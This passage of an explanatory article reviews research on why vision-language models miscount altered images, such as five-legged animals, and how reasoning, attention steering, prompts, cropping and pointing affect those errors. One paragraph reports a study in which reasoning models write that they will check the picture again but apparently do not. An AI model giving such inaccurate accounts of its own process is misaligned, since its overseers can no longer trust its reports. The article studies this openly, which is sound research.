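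GPT-5.5's gain of seven pictures is modest evidence that reasoning helps, since each task has only five pictures. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models fail to get the right evidence from the image, rather than running out of reasoning steps. Writing and running image-analysis code helped more, and three coding agents solved between 24.7 and 50.6 per cent.

In two of the tasks, which had ten pictures in total, GPT-5.5 gave a default answer more often as its reasoning effort increased. It had to name the parts that differed between two panels, or answer "none".

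| GPT-5.5's reasoning effort | Real differences missed (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 21 |
| Low | 96 | 0 |
| Medium | 100 | 0 |
| High | 100 | 0 |
| Highest | 100 | 0 |

Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 reported 27 per cent of the real differences but also 21 per cent of the places where nothing had changed, so it did little better than guessing. With more reasoning, it stopped guessing and missed every difference. Answering "none" is a cautious default here, not a learned fact like "pumas have four legs", but the result suggests that reasoning can make a model settle on its default when it can't make out the evidence. The pattern was not general, as Fable 5 missed 96 per cent of the differences at low effort, 77 per cent at its second-highest setting and 88 per cent at the highest.

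Extra reasoning also brought far smaller gains on visual perception than on text and symbolic tasks in a much easier test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Google wrote its 544 questions, which most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They chose questions that at least one leading model had got wrong. The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers across all the models.

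Counting remains difficult for newer models too. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models three attempts at each question and marked it as solved if any attempt was right. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best counting score, 27.5 per cent. The researchers had checked that people could answer every question and removed those that were too easy for models, so the remaining questions were deliberately hard for models. They did not vary reasoning effort.

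Inspecting an image more often doesn't guarantee a better answer. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tested models on questions about scientific images and gave them tools for running code and inspecting the images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol 59 per cent, although Sonnet made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question. Because these are different models, the comparison can't show how more inspection would affect either one.

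The gains may be small partly because most visual errors happen when a model first interprets the picture, before it reasons about it. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) read models' reasoning on visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. About 80 per cent of the failures came from misreading the picture.

The content of a model's reasoning may therefore matter more than its length. Wang and colleagues had models describe each picture separately before trying to solve the puzzle, and told them to attend to things like objects, colours and shapes. The same model solved more puzzles this way than when it worked on all the pictures at once. A weaker model given a stronger model's descriptions scored nearly as well as the stronger model. A description of the five-legged puma, however, would help only if the model counted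 the legs while writing it.

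## Measurements inside the model

Reasoning can recover the puma's fifth leg only if the vision encoder has captured it. Measurements inside several openly available models mostly suggest that such evidence reaches the language model, which then fails to use it. But nearly all of these models answered without reasoning, so the measurements don't show whether reasoning would recover the evidence.

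### Reading the leg count from a model's internal numbers

Vo and colleagues looked for the extra leg with linear probing, which tests whether a very simple classifier can read a fact from a model's internal numbers. They probed LLaVA-OneVision-S, which joins a vision encoder to a small language model with half a billion weights. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers generated 6,594 pictures of mammals with four or five legs. They used 5,598 to train the classifier, 300 to check it during development and 696 for the final test.
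2. They ran each picture through the model and recorded its internal numbers at one point. The encoder's output, averaged over the whole picture, is a list of 1,152 numbers.
3. They trained the classifier to tell the two kinds of animal apart from these lists, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. They counted how often the classifier was right on the test pictures.

The classifier multiplies each recorded number *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the results with a constant *b*, and turns the sum into a probability:

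probability of five legs = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b))

Training sets only the classifier's weights and constant, so the classifier can do little visual analysis of its own. A high score therefore means that the two kinds of picture were already easy to tell apart at that point in the model.

Vo and colleagues probed the model at three points. They also used pictures cropped to the lower half of the animal, and plain drawings of four or five rectangles. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%.

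| | Animals, full picture | Animals, cropped to the legs | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the vision encoder's output | 95.26 | 95.98 | 99.42 |
| Classifier after the connecting module | 91.24 | 93.39 | 98.41 |
| Classifier on the language model's last layer | 89.08 | 95.40 | 100.00 |
| The full model's own answers | 49.71 | 41.95 | 65.52 |

On the full pictures, the model answered "four" for 99.43 per cent of the five-legged animals. Its accuracy was 49.71 per cent, about what it would get by always answering "four".

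Vo and colleagues conclude that the encoder detects the change and the language model overrides it with memorised knowledge. They also take the fall from 95 to 89 per cent as a sign that the language model gradually pulls its internal numbers towards the prior. This second claim is weaker, because about two thirds of the fall happens in the connecting module, before the language model begins, and on the cropped pictures the score rises again inside the language model.

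Most of the evidence is therefore still present in the last layer, but the model fails to turn it into an answer. One possible reason is that the classifier reads an average over many tokens, while the model computes its answer from the last token alone. The leg count could be present in the average but not reach the last token.

The rectangles help separate visual bias from a general difficulty with counting. Nobody expects a drawing to contain four rectangles, yet the model got only 65.52 per cent right while the classifier was almost perfect. Part of the model's failure on animals is therefore probably unrelated to any prior. Cropping the animals also suggests a difficulty with counting. The model answered "four" less often (78.30 per cent), but its accuracy fell too, so most of the numbers it gave instead were wrong.

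These measurements also come from one small model without a thinking mode, and a larger language model might use the same encoder better. A probe shows that information is present, which doesn't mean that the model can use it. The classifier was trained on thousands of labelled examples of one distinction, while the model has to answer whatever question it gets.

The classifier may have detected traces of image editing rather than the number of legs. An image generator made the probe's five-legged animals, like those in VLMBias, by editing pictures of four-legged ones, which may have left faint traces. The rectangles presumably have no such traces, so they are better evidence that the encoder represents number, though only for very simple shapes.

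### Attention to the right place with the wrong answer

Attention maps are another way to check whether visual evidence reaches the model. Vo and colleagues mapped where Qwen2.5-VL-7B attended in its last layer as it wrote its answer. On an Audi logo altered to have five circles, it attended strongly to all five but answered "4". They found the same mismatch on flags, patterned grids and three-legged animals. These are individual examples, and strong attention to five overlapping circles doesn't prove that the model registered them as separate.

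*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made a larger comparison using pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. In several model families, the early layers attended mainly to the text of the question. Later layers concentrated on small parts of the picture and attended more to the marked region than to the rest, even when the model answered wrongly.

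The researchers then used this attention to edit the picture. With about 100 marked examples, they identified the tenth of a model's layers whose attention best matched the marked regions. For each new question, they averaged the attention in those layers, smoothed it into a map with a value *e* for every pixel, and darkened the parts that received little attention:

new pixel = (0.5 + 0.5 × e) × old pixel

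A pixel with an *e* of 1 keeps its brightness, and one with an *e* of 0 loses half of it. The model then answered from the edited picture, which raised accuracy by an average of 5.67 points across eight models. A text instruction to attend to the visual evidence raised it by only about 0.1 points.

Four of the eight models, including the one with the largest gain (11.1 points), used an attention map from Qwen2.5-VL because of a technical problem with reading their own attention. The four that used their own maps gained 5.5 points on average, so the result doesn't depend on using another model's map. But most of the questions were about finding text in documents and photographs, where there is often no strong prior to overcome. The gain shows that models underuse evidence they have located, but it is weak evidence of how they would handle something that contradicts a strong prior, such as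 a fifth leg.

Alzahrani and colleagues measured attention on the altered half of CounterCount, where the pictures do contradict a prior. They marked the edited parts of each picture by hand, such as a giraffe's extra heads, and measured how much attention each image token there received from the last input token, from which the model predicts the answer. Averaged over the layers, the edited region received 35.2 per cent more attention when Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. For Gemma-3-4B the difference was 19.6 per cent.

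This fits with the other two studies. When a model answers wrongly, it can still give the right region more attention than the rest of the picture, but less than when it answers correctly. This difference alone doesn't show that low attention causes the errors, because a large, clear extra part could both attract attention and be easy to count. Pictures with parts removed may also contribute to the difference, since models usually get them wrong and a missing leg leaves little to attend to.

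### Raising attention to the counted parts

To test for a causal effect, Alzahrani and colleagues changed the attention directly in 14 open models. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which distribute attention over the input separately. A head first gives every token *j* a raw score *z*, then converts the scores into shares that add up to one:

share of token j = e^(zⱼ) ÷ sum of e^(z) over all tokens

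The researchers adjusted the raw scores of the image tokens before this conversion:

- in the marked region: new z = z + log α
- elsewhere in the picture: new z = z + log β

Adding log α to a score z multiplies e^z by α. The text tokens keep their scores, but their shares of attention shrink because all shares must sum to one. With α = 3 and β = 1, each marked token's weight triples relative to the text and unmarked image tokens. Setting β to 0 removes all of the head's attention from the rest of the image.

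In an invented example, a head gives 5 per cent of its attention to the counted parts, 15 per cent to the rest of the picture and 80 per cent to the text. Setting α to 3 raises the counted parts' share to 15 ÷ (15 + 15 + 80), or about 14 per cent. Also blocking out the rest of the picture raises it to 15 ÷ (15 + 80), or about 16 per cent.

Alzahrani and colleagues changed only the heads that already tended to favour the marked regions. They tried 12 settings, combining an α of 2 or 3, a β of 0 or 1, and the top 5, 7 or 10 per cent of heads. They reported the best setting for each model. On multiple-choice questions about the altered pictures, accuracy rose by 3.3 points on average and the bias rate fell by 4.0 points. On open questions, accuracy rose by 2.7 points.

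All 14 models improved, with gains from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B (five more correct answers out of 554) to 5.8 points for Qwen3-VL-8B. These gains are inflated because the researchers picked the best of 12 settings on the same pictures they used to measure improvement, and they describe the result as an upper bound.

They also argue that the method adds no information because it only reweights what the model has already received. It adds nothing to the image, but the hand-drawn markings give the model the location of the edit. In ordinary use, the model would have to find the fifth leg without them.

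The same study tested both the attention adjustment and thinking on four models. On average, the attention adjustment raised their multiple-choice accuracy by 2.9 points, and thinking raised it by 3.8. Most errors remained in both cases. It is unknown whether the two methods corrected errors on the same pictures, so the similar gains are not evidence that thinking works by increasing attention to the counted parts.

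Raising attention to the *whole* image seems to do less. When Lyu and colleagues did this in two reasoning models, it barely helped the models recover from a false statement in their own reasoning. The task was different, but the benefit may depend on directing attention to the relevant detail. If so, the image's falling share of attention during long reasoning may matter less than which part of the image the remaining attention goes to.

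### How the prior and the picture compete

Two studies tried to find where in a model conflicts between prior knowledge and the image are resolved, and then to control which one the model follows. In both studies, the models usually followed the image, unlike in the leg-counting tests.

*Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested LLaVA-NeXT, Qwen2-VL and Janus-Pro, three models of about 7 billion weights, on edited pictures. The edits gave objects the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry, or the wrong relative size, such as a fly bigger than a strawberry. When asked "What color is this strawberry?", the models were right about 82 to 84 per cent of the time on pictures with altered colours, compared with 82 to 87 per cent on ordinary ones. In most of their errors, they confused similar shades, such as gold and orange.

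When the models were shown a blue strawberry and asked what colour *most* strawberries are, they gave the usual colour only 38 to 47 per cent of the time. The picture often overrode knowledge that the question called for. Priors may be much stronger in counting because an extra leg is a small part of an animal that otherwise looks normal, whereas a blue strawberry is blue all over.

The researchers followed the conflict through the layers by converting each layer's hidden state into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. When LLaVA-NeXT was asked about most strawberries, "red" tended to be more probable than "blue" in the middle and later layers, but "blue" overtook it near the end. The more probable colour changed at least once on 58 per cent of the colour questions in LLaVA-NeXT, 25 per cent in Qwen2-VL and 11 per cent in Janus-Pro. When asked about *this* strawberry, the models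 settled on the picture's colour by the middle layers, although the probability of the usual colour still rose slightly later on.

Golovanevsky and colleagues then steered the models towards one side or the other. They showed a model the same altered picture with each of the two questions and averaged the difference between the hidden states:

steering direction = average of (state with "this" − state with "most")

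Adding this direction to the last token's hidden state over several layers changed the answer from the usual one to the one in the picture in 92.5 per cent of colour cases and 74.6 per cent of size cases. Steering in the opposite direction changed the answer from the one in the picture to the usual one in only about 53 per cent of colour cases and 42 per cent of size cases. Steering towards the picture also increased attention to the image far more than rewording the question did.

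These effects are much larger than those of the attention adjustment on CounterCount, but they may not mean that the models perceived more. The direction comes from the difference between two questions, so adding it could just make a model answer about this strawberry when it was asked about strawberries in general. A model that says "four" about the puma is already answering a question about the animal in the picture, so the same method might help it less.

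Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, traced the conflict to individual attention heads in LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma-3-12B. They showed the models absurd scenes, such as a wolf howling at the sun, and gave them a sentence to complete, such as "The wolf is howling at the". LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78 per cent without the picture and 17 per cent with it, while "sun" rose to 26 per cent. Across 436 such scenes, LLaVA-NeXT preferred the commonsense word to the one that fitted the picture only 27 per cent of the time.

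Each layer of these models has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Ortu and colleagues found that the attention heads tended to favour the picture and the MLPs tended to favour the model's stored knowledge, most strongly in the last layers. Only a few heads clearly favoured one or the other. From the 1,024 heads in LLaVA-NeXT, the researchers selected the 20 that most favoured the picture and the 20 that most favoured stored knowledge. The picture heads gave about 60 per cent of their attention to the image, compared with less than 30 per cent for the knowledge heads.

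They then changed the attention of these 40 heads at the last token:

- picture heads: attention to the image × (1 − λ)
- knowledge heads: attention to the text × (1 + λ)

A positive λ, which favours the prior, raised the share of commonsense answers in LLaVA-NeXT from 27 to as much as 74 per cent, and a negative λ, which favours the picture, lowered it to 16 per cent. In Gemma-3, a positive λ raised the share from 18 to 83 per cent. Changing 100 randomly chosen heads had little effect. Suppressing the picture heads' attention to the image did not change accuracy on the POPE questions about objects, so these heads seem to matter mainly when the picture and the prior disagree.

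The large changes were all towards the prior. Moving the model towards the picture, as a defence against visual bias would have to do, lowered the share of commonsense answers by only 11 points. There was less room to move in that direction because the model's answers already followed the picture in most scenes. Repeating the intervention on altered animals, where answers usually follow the prior, would be a better test.

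In both studies, the picture or the prior prevails late in the model's computation of a single token. A reasoning model repeats this computation for every token it writes, so each mention of the legs is another chance for the picture to override the prior. But if nothing changes between steps, the prior has the same advantage each time.

### Checking the picture again or repeating the first answer

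Reasoning models often write that they will check the picture again. *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (2026) tested whether they do by replacing the picture with another after such a statement. A model that checked should notice the swap and answer as well as if it had seen the new picture from the start. The models tended to miss the swap, and more so after longer reasoning. The test is artificial, because a picture never changes during normal use and the earlier reasoning describes the old one. Still, the results show that a model's statement that it will check the picture is poor evidence that it does.

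Lyu and colleagues found a similar gap. Models that adopted a false statement almost never questioned it as they reasoned. Training them on examples of successful recovery taught them to verify, even when false statements were presented in a way that the training had not included. The ability to check may therefore depend largely on training.

A toy calculation shows why it matters whether a reasoning step adds new evidence. The numbers are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose that only "four" and "five" are possible, and that the model's prior favours "four" by 19 to 1. One look at the picture then provides evidence of 10 to 1 for "five", meaning that what the model registers is ten times as likely if the puma has five legs as if it has four. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplication:

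odds of "five" after looking = prior odds × strength of the evidence = 1/19 × 10 = 10/19

This gives "five" a probability of 10 ÷ (10 + 19), or about 34 per cent, so the model still favours "four" despite good evidence for the fifth leg. Evidence of 10 to 1 is plausible. A classifier that is right 91 per cent of the time, with errors equally common in both directions, provides roughly that much. The VLMBias probe reached that accuracy after the connecting module.

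What happens next depends on the reasoning step:

| What the reasoning step does | Odds of "five" to "four" | Probability of "five" |
|---|---|---|
| Restates the first impression | 10 to 19 | 34% |
| Takes a second, independent look (10 to 1 for "five") | 100 to 19 | 84% |
| Takes a second look that adds little (2 to 1 for "five") | 20 to 19 | 51% |
| Treats its own statement "four legs" as new evidence (2 to 1 for "four") | 10 to 38 | 21% |

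Restating the first impression adds no evidence, so the probability should stay at 34 per cent however many times the model does it. If the restatements raise the probability as new evidence would, reasoning makes the bias worse.

A second look at the image is hard to make fully independent of the first, because every reasoning step uses the same image tokens. If the encoder has merged two legs that stand close together, each new look will contain the same mistake. Counting the legs one by one could still add evidence that the first look did not use, which would put the result between 34 and 84 per cent.

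## Changing the prompt, the picture or the tools

Removing the backgrounds from the VLMBias pictures raised the five models' average accuracy from 17 to 38 per cent. Thinking added far less on CounterCount, 3.8 points, though the two tests use different pictures and models. The reasoning models gained less than the others from removing the backgrounds, and they lost more accuracy when Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name on the picture. Most instructions made about as little difference as thinking did.

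The table shows the average change in accuracy on VLMBias, in percentage points, calculated from the published figures for each model.

| Change | Three reasoning models | Two models without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject's name written on the picture | −5.7 | −2.7 |
| Instruction to rely only on the picture | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| Request to double-check the answer | +2.4 | +3.2 |
| Background removed | +17.9 | +25.9 |

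The three reasoning models all did worse than the two models without reasoning, both with the written names and with the removed backgrounds. For each change, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, so five models again give only weak evidence.

### Naming the subject

Vo and colleagues added a strip above each picture with the subject's name, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", and left the picture itself unchanged. The name "Adidas" doesn't show how many stripes are in the picture, but it may strengthen a model's expectation that there are three. Accuracy fell by 4.0 to 6.6 percentage points in the reasoning models and by 2.7 to 2.8 points in the others. This eliminated the reasoning models' lead, leaving the two groups at 12.6 and 12.5 per cent.

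The reasoning models started with higher accuracy, but they also lost a larger share of it, 25 to 35 per cent compared with 17 to 19 per cent for the other two.

The researchers also put the name in the question, so that "the left shoe" became "the left Nike shoe". In a test of one model from each group, accuracy fell by 7.1 points for o4-mini, which reasons, and by 2.4 points for Sonnet 3.7, which answered without reasoning. Most of o4-mini's loss came from chess pieces, where its score dropped from 44 to 16 per cent. Without that task, o4-mini lost 3.5 points and Sonnet 3.7 lost 1.7.

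Reasoning models had a clear lead only on chess pieces, and that lead seems to depend on the wording of the question. This is some evidence against the idea that they do well at chess by listing the pieces square by square, because a careful list should come out the same whatever name the question uses for the game. One possible explanation is that the name appears early in the written reasoning and leads the model to recall the standard set of 32 pieces.

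Alzahrani and colleagues made the opposite change on CounterCount, replacing names such as "parrot" with general words such as "animal". Accuracy and the bias rate barely changed. They conclude that recognizing the subject in the picture triggers a model's prior, whether or not the question names it. They ran this test with reasoning off, so names could still have a larger effect when a model reasons.

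### Instructions to look more carefully

In VLMBias, an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and answer only from what was visible raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 points. A follow-up message asking models to double-check their answers raised it by 2.7 points. Neither the reasoning models nor the others consistently gained more.

The published replies show how such checks can fail. Sonnet 3.7 counted two legs on a three-legged rooster and, when asked to double-check, wrote that it could clearly see the rooster standing on two legs. For an American flag with 12 stripes, the instruction to rely on the picture changed Sonnet's answer from 13, the usual number of stripes, to 7, which was also wrong.

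For the animals, Vo and colleagues also told models to locate each leg, count the legs one by one and then give the total. This is a rough test of reasoning within a single model, because it makes Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4.1 write out steps they would otherwise skip. Sonnet's accuracy rose from 0 to 1.8 per cent and GPT-4.1's from 9.5 to 10.6 per cent, but GPT-4.1's bias rate also rose, from 79.7 to 82.8 per cent. The three reasoning models changed by less than one percentage point.

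When shown a five-legged lion, all five models followed the instruction by listing two front legs and two hind legs, then answered "four". Qwen3-VL-2B Thinking made the same kind of mistake when it listed the fingers of the six-fingered hand.

The warning in CounterCount, that some images were digitally altered and might show unrealistic counts, worked somewhat better. Average accuracy across the 16 models rose from 49.5 to 53.8 per cent, and the bias rate fell by 4.8 points. The warning may have helped more because it suggested that the usual count could be wrong, which a request to look carefully does not. It had little effect on answers about ordinary pictures, so the models did not simply start rejecting the usual count everywhere. People scored about the same with the warning (97.8 per cent) as without it (97.5 per cent).

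The warning helped about as much as thinking did, but Alzahrani and colleagues gave it with reasoning off, so it is unclear whether the two gains would add up.

### Labelled examples and hints

The largest difference between a reasoning model and one without reasoning appeared when Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini, which reasons, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't, examples of unusual animals. Before each question about an altered animal, they showed the model two other pictures, one labeled as having four legs and the other five. In a second version, the labels added that someone had verified the count. A third version also added a hint that the animal in the question had an unusual number of legs.

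The table gives the results as percentages of all answers. The "other" columns follow from the accuracy and the bias rate.

| | o4-mini: correct | o4-mini: usual count | o4-mini: other | GPT-4.1: correct | GPT-4.1: usual count | GPT-4.1: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.18 | 97.25 | 2.57 | 9.52 | 79.67 | 10.81 |
| Two labelled examples | 1.84 | 80.51 | 17.65 | 25.27 | 70.70 | 4.03 |
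| Examples with "verified" labels | 2.57 | 77.94 | 19.49 | 23.81 | 72.53 | 3.66 |
| "Verified" labels and a hint | 8.30 | 13.04 | 78.66 | 60.81 | 30.40 | 8.79 |

The examples alone raised GPT-4.1's accuracy by almost 16 points and o4-mini's by less than 2. With the hint, o4-mini largely stopped giving the usual count, and its bias rate fell by 84 points. Its accuracy rose by only 8 points because nearly four fifths of its answers were some other wrong number. In one case, it counted six legs on a five-legged animal.

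GPT-4.1's 61 per cent may also overstate how well it counted. The only unusual number of legs in its examples was five, and 68 of the 91 altered animals have five legs. A model that answered "five" every time would score 75 per cent without using the picture. Testing ordinary animals with the same examples would show whether the model was copying the answer, but the published results cover only altered animals.

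In at least two replies, o4-mini disputed example labels that were correct. It answered "four" for a five-legged tiger and wrote that one of the example captions had "mistakenly claimed five legs". In a reply about a cat, it wrote that the examples showed why one can't trust labels and must look at the image.

Vo and colleagues interpret this as the model distrusting the labels and returning to its prior. Poor perception could also explain it, since a model that perceives only four legs in the example has reason to reject a label of five. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the explanation may not describe how o4-mini reached its answer. The comparison also covers only two models, which differ in more than reasoning, so it can't show that reasoning made o4-mini resist the examples.

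### Showing the ordinary picture as well

To make an extra leg easier to notice, Vo and colleagues showed each altered animal beside the original and asked whether the two had the same number of legs. The correct answer was always "no", but the five models gave it for only 12 per cent of the pairs on average. Of the 91 pairs, o4-mini got 14 right and the others got 9 or 10 each, so reasoning made a difference of a few pairs at most.

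Sun and colleagues had more success with paired pictures on PriVE-Bench, where they switched reasoning off or set it to the minimum. Seven of the eight models became more accurate, and the average gain was 5 points. Accuracy on counting rose by an average of 12 points, about three times the gain from thinking on CounterCount.

For Qwen3-VL-8B, however, the second picture lowered the bias rate on counting by almost 24 points without improving accuracy, because answers that were neither biased nor correct rose by 24 points. Pairs also lowered average accuracy by 17 points on questions that required noticing that an object lacked an expected part, and only GPT-5 improved. Sun and colleagues suggest that seeing the complete object can strengthen the expectation that the part is there.

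### Subtracting the prior

Chen and colleagues, in their paper on conflicts between priors and visual evidence, correct for the prior without changing the picture or asking the model to reason. They first ask the question without the picture to find out which answer the model prefers from general knowledge. They then subtract some of that preference from the model's scores with the picture:

corrected score = score with picture − λ × score without picture

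Before subtracting, they shift each set of scores so that it averages zero. A larger λ removes more of the prior. In this invented example, λ is 0.5 and the picture shows a puma with five legs:

| Answer | Score with picture | Score without picture | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.65 |
| Four | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Five | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.05 |
| Six | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.65 |

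"Four" scores higher at first, but much of its score doesn't depend on the picture. The correction puts "five" ahead because the picture supports "five" almost as strongly as it supports "four", while the prior supports "five" much less. With an ordinary puma, the picture would give "four" a much larger lead, so "four" would normally stay ahead after the subtraction.

A fixed correction strength (λ) could still make correct answers about ordinary pictures wrong. The researchers therefore used 70 pairs of pictures from CDH-Bench to learn how strongly to correct in different situations. Their method also keeps the original answer unless the corrected one leads by a large enough margin.

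On the other 230 pairs, multiple-choice accuracy on altered pictures rose by 7.8 points for Qwen3-VL-32B and 7.0 points for LLaVA-1.6-34B. For Qwen, the method corrected 21 wrong answers and made three correct ones wrong. Accuracy on ordinary pictures changed by less than half a point in both models. These gains are about twice the gain from thinking on CounterCount. They suggest that the scores often contain usable evidence for the correct answer even when the model answers from its prior.

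The method works in fewer cases than thinking does, though. It needs a fixed list of possible answers, so it can't correct a model that has to supply the number itself. Its training also used the same kinds of altered pictures as the test. Because it scores the possible answers directly, the results don't show how well it would work after a chain of reasoning.

### Hiding the surroundings

If a model answers "four" because it recognises a puma, hiding everything except the parts it has to count should make that answer less likely. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this on CounterCount by blurring the rest of each image. With reasoning off, average accuracy across the 16 models rose by 4.3 points and the average bias rate fell by 4.8 points, the same changes as with the warning.

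The researchers see this as evidence that recognizing the subject causes part of the bias. The effect may be small because a sharp leg or feather can still reveal the animal. But a sharp patch in a blurred picture also shows the model where to look, which could help even if recognition caused none of the bias. Like the attention adjustment, the method depends on hand-drawn markings.

The changes to the VLMBias pictures were more drastic. Vo and colleagues used software to cut the animals and logos out of their surroundings. For the other tasks, they used code to remove the background or make it look substantially different from the original. These are the results for each model, in per cent:

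| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Bias rate before | Bias rate after | Other errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 16.0 | 40.7 | 76.8 | 40.0 | 19.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 18.5 | 35.3 | 74.8 | 34.6 | 30.1 |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 20.3 | 32.5 | 73.7 | 28.5 | 39.0 |
| Sonnet 3.7 (no reasoning) | 16.6 | 42.5 | 76.6 | 39.7 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (no reasoning) | 13.9 | 39.7 | 76.6 | 32.7 | 27.6 |

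The average gain of 21 points is by far the largest from any change that Vo and colleagues tested on all seven tasks. The reasoning models had been ahead, but after this change they scored 36 per cent and the others scored 41.

The bias rate fell by about 40 points in both groups, so greater reliance on the prior does not explain why the reasoning models fell behind. They replaced more of their canonical answers with other wrong answers. o4-mini ended with the lowest bias rate of the five models and also the lowest accuracy. Its errors on these pictures seem to come more from inaccurate counting than from the prior.

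The large gain doesn't mean that background scenery, such as the grass behind a puma, causes most of the bias, because the new pictures may have been less familiar and made counting easier. Cutting out a small car logo removes distractions, and a flag with a different background may no longer look like the flag whose stars the model remembers. The published averages also don't show how much each task contributed to the gain.

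### Cropping and zooming

Vo and colleagues conclude from the background experiment that models would count much better if they could crop pictures accurately. Sun and colleagues tested ready-made crops in PriVE-Tools, an extension of PriVE-Bench. They gave models either an enlarged crop of the relevant region or a "zoom panel", which shows the whole picture alongside an enlarged part. Reasoning was again off or set to the minimum.

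The better of the two views, crops or zoom panels, raised accuracy by 4.5 points for GPT-5 and 11.8 points for Claude Sonnet 4. For the six open models, the change ranged from −5.7 to +0.5 points. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they use whichever view worked better for each model. Averaged over all eight models, crops lowered accuracy by 0.9 points and zoom panels by 0.2.

The added views did not improve counting. Even the zoom panel, the better view for that task, lowered average accuracy by 3.1 points and raised the bias rate by 1.0 point. The researchers had prepared the views around the altered part, so the models didn't have to find it. Enlarging the right place is evidently not enough to make a model count what is there, at least when the prompt also states the usual expectation, as it did here.

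In ordinary use, a model has to decide for itself when and where to crop. Vo and colleagues tested this by running o4-mini in ChatGPT, where it could write code to crop and enlarge the picture while reasoning. They compared it with the same model without tools, run through OpenAI's API. Both versions received only the largest pictures.

Accuracy was 25.08 per cent with tools and 23.18 per cent without, a gain of 1.9 points, and the bias rate was 2.1 points lower with tools. Other differences between ChatGPT and the API could explain some of these small changes. The study also reports a gain of 4.8 points, but that compares the tool version with o4-mini's average over all three picture sizes.

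The gain was small partly because o4-mini used its tools on only 29.66 per cent of the questions, averaged over the seven tasks. The share ranged from 7 per cent for illusions to 47 per cent for patterned grids. When it did use them, it averaged 51.59 per cent accuracy. Vo and colleagues take this as evidence that tools are highly effective when the model uses them.

But the figure doesn't measure the effect of tools, because o4-mini chose which questions to use them on and might have answered many of those correctly without them. The 26.5-point improvement the researchers report is the tool version's accuracy on the questions where it used tools minus its overall accuracy. A fair comparison would need o4-mini's accuracy on those same questions without tools.

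The chess-piece task shows how misleading this can be. The published percentages correspond to these numbers of correct answers:

| o4-mini on 96 chess-piece questions | Questions | Correct | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT version, tools used | 36 | 27 | 75 |
| ChatGPT version, tools not used | 60 | 22 | 37 |
| ChatGPT version, all questions | 96 | 49 | 51 |
| Version without tools, all questions | 96 | 51 | 53 |

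o4-mini was twice as accurate on questions where it used tools, but having tools available did not improve its total score. The simplest explanation is that it tended to use them on questions it could answer anyway.

The animal questions are better evidence that tools help. Without tools, o4-mini got none of the 182 questions right. With tools available, it got six right, and it had used them on all six. However, it used tools on 72 animal questions in total and still gave the usual number of legs on 57 of them.

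In one successful case, o4-mini cropped the picture to the legs and counted five. In a failed case, it cropped a picture of a five-legged cow so tightly that the rear legs were missing, but concluded that "all four legs are visible". It answered "four", so cropping had not replaced its prior expectation that cows have four legs.

### Pointing at each object

The models with the strongest results on animals had been trained to point at each object they count. Vo and colleagues tested Moondream-2B and two sizes of another open model, Molmo. They averaged 36.0 per cent accuracy over the seven tasks, with a bias rate of 34.5 per cent. That accuracy is about twice the average of the three reasoning models in the main comparison, and higher than GPT-5's 30.7 per cent.

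| | Accuracy, all tasks (%) | Bias rate, all tasks (%) | Accuracy, animal legs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream-2B | 33.3 | 46.8 | 74.4 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 38.4 | 32.8 | 45.8 |
| Molmo-72B | 36.4 | 23.9 | 48.9 |
| Average of the five main models | 17.1 | 75.7 | 2.1 |

Pointing may help because it ties the total to particular places in the picture. In the counting tasks, the researchers used a Moondream function that returns only a list of positions, and they counted the positions to get the answer. The model never had to write a number, which its prior could have influenced, but the prior could still affect where it placed the points.

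The method has limits. Moondream scored zero on the patterned grids and less than 2 per cent on the game boards, and it often failed when objects were close together. The three models were also trained on special material for counting, so their lead over the reasoning models may come partly from better counting in general. The study doesn't compare them with versions that had the same training but couldn't point.

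The two Molmo models could decide whether to point, and they pointed on about half of the questions. When they pointed, their accuracy on animals was 83 and 90 per cent. These figures have the same weakness as o4-mini's accuracy with tools, because the models chose which questions to point on.

Changing the wording of the questions provides a better test. When questions began with "Count" instead of "How many", the Molmo models pointed on 63 per cent of them, up from 39 per cent, and their average accuracy rose from 29.5 to 45.3 per cent. The pictures were the same, so easier questions can't explain the gain. Among the five main models, which didn't point, the same change raised accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points.
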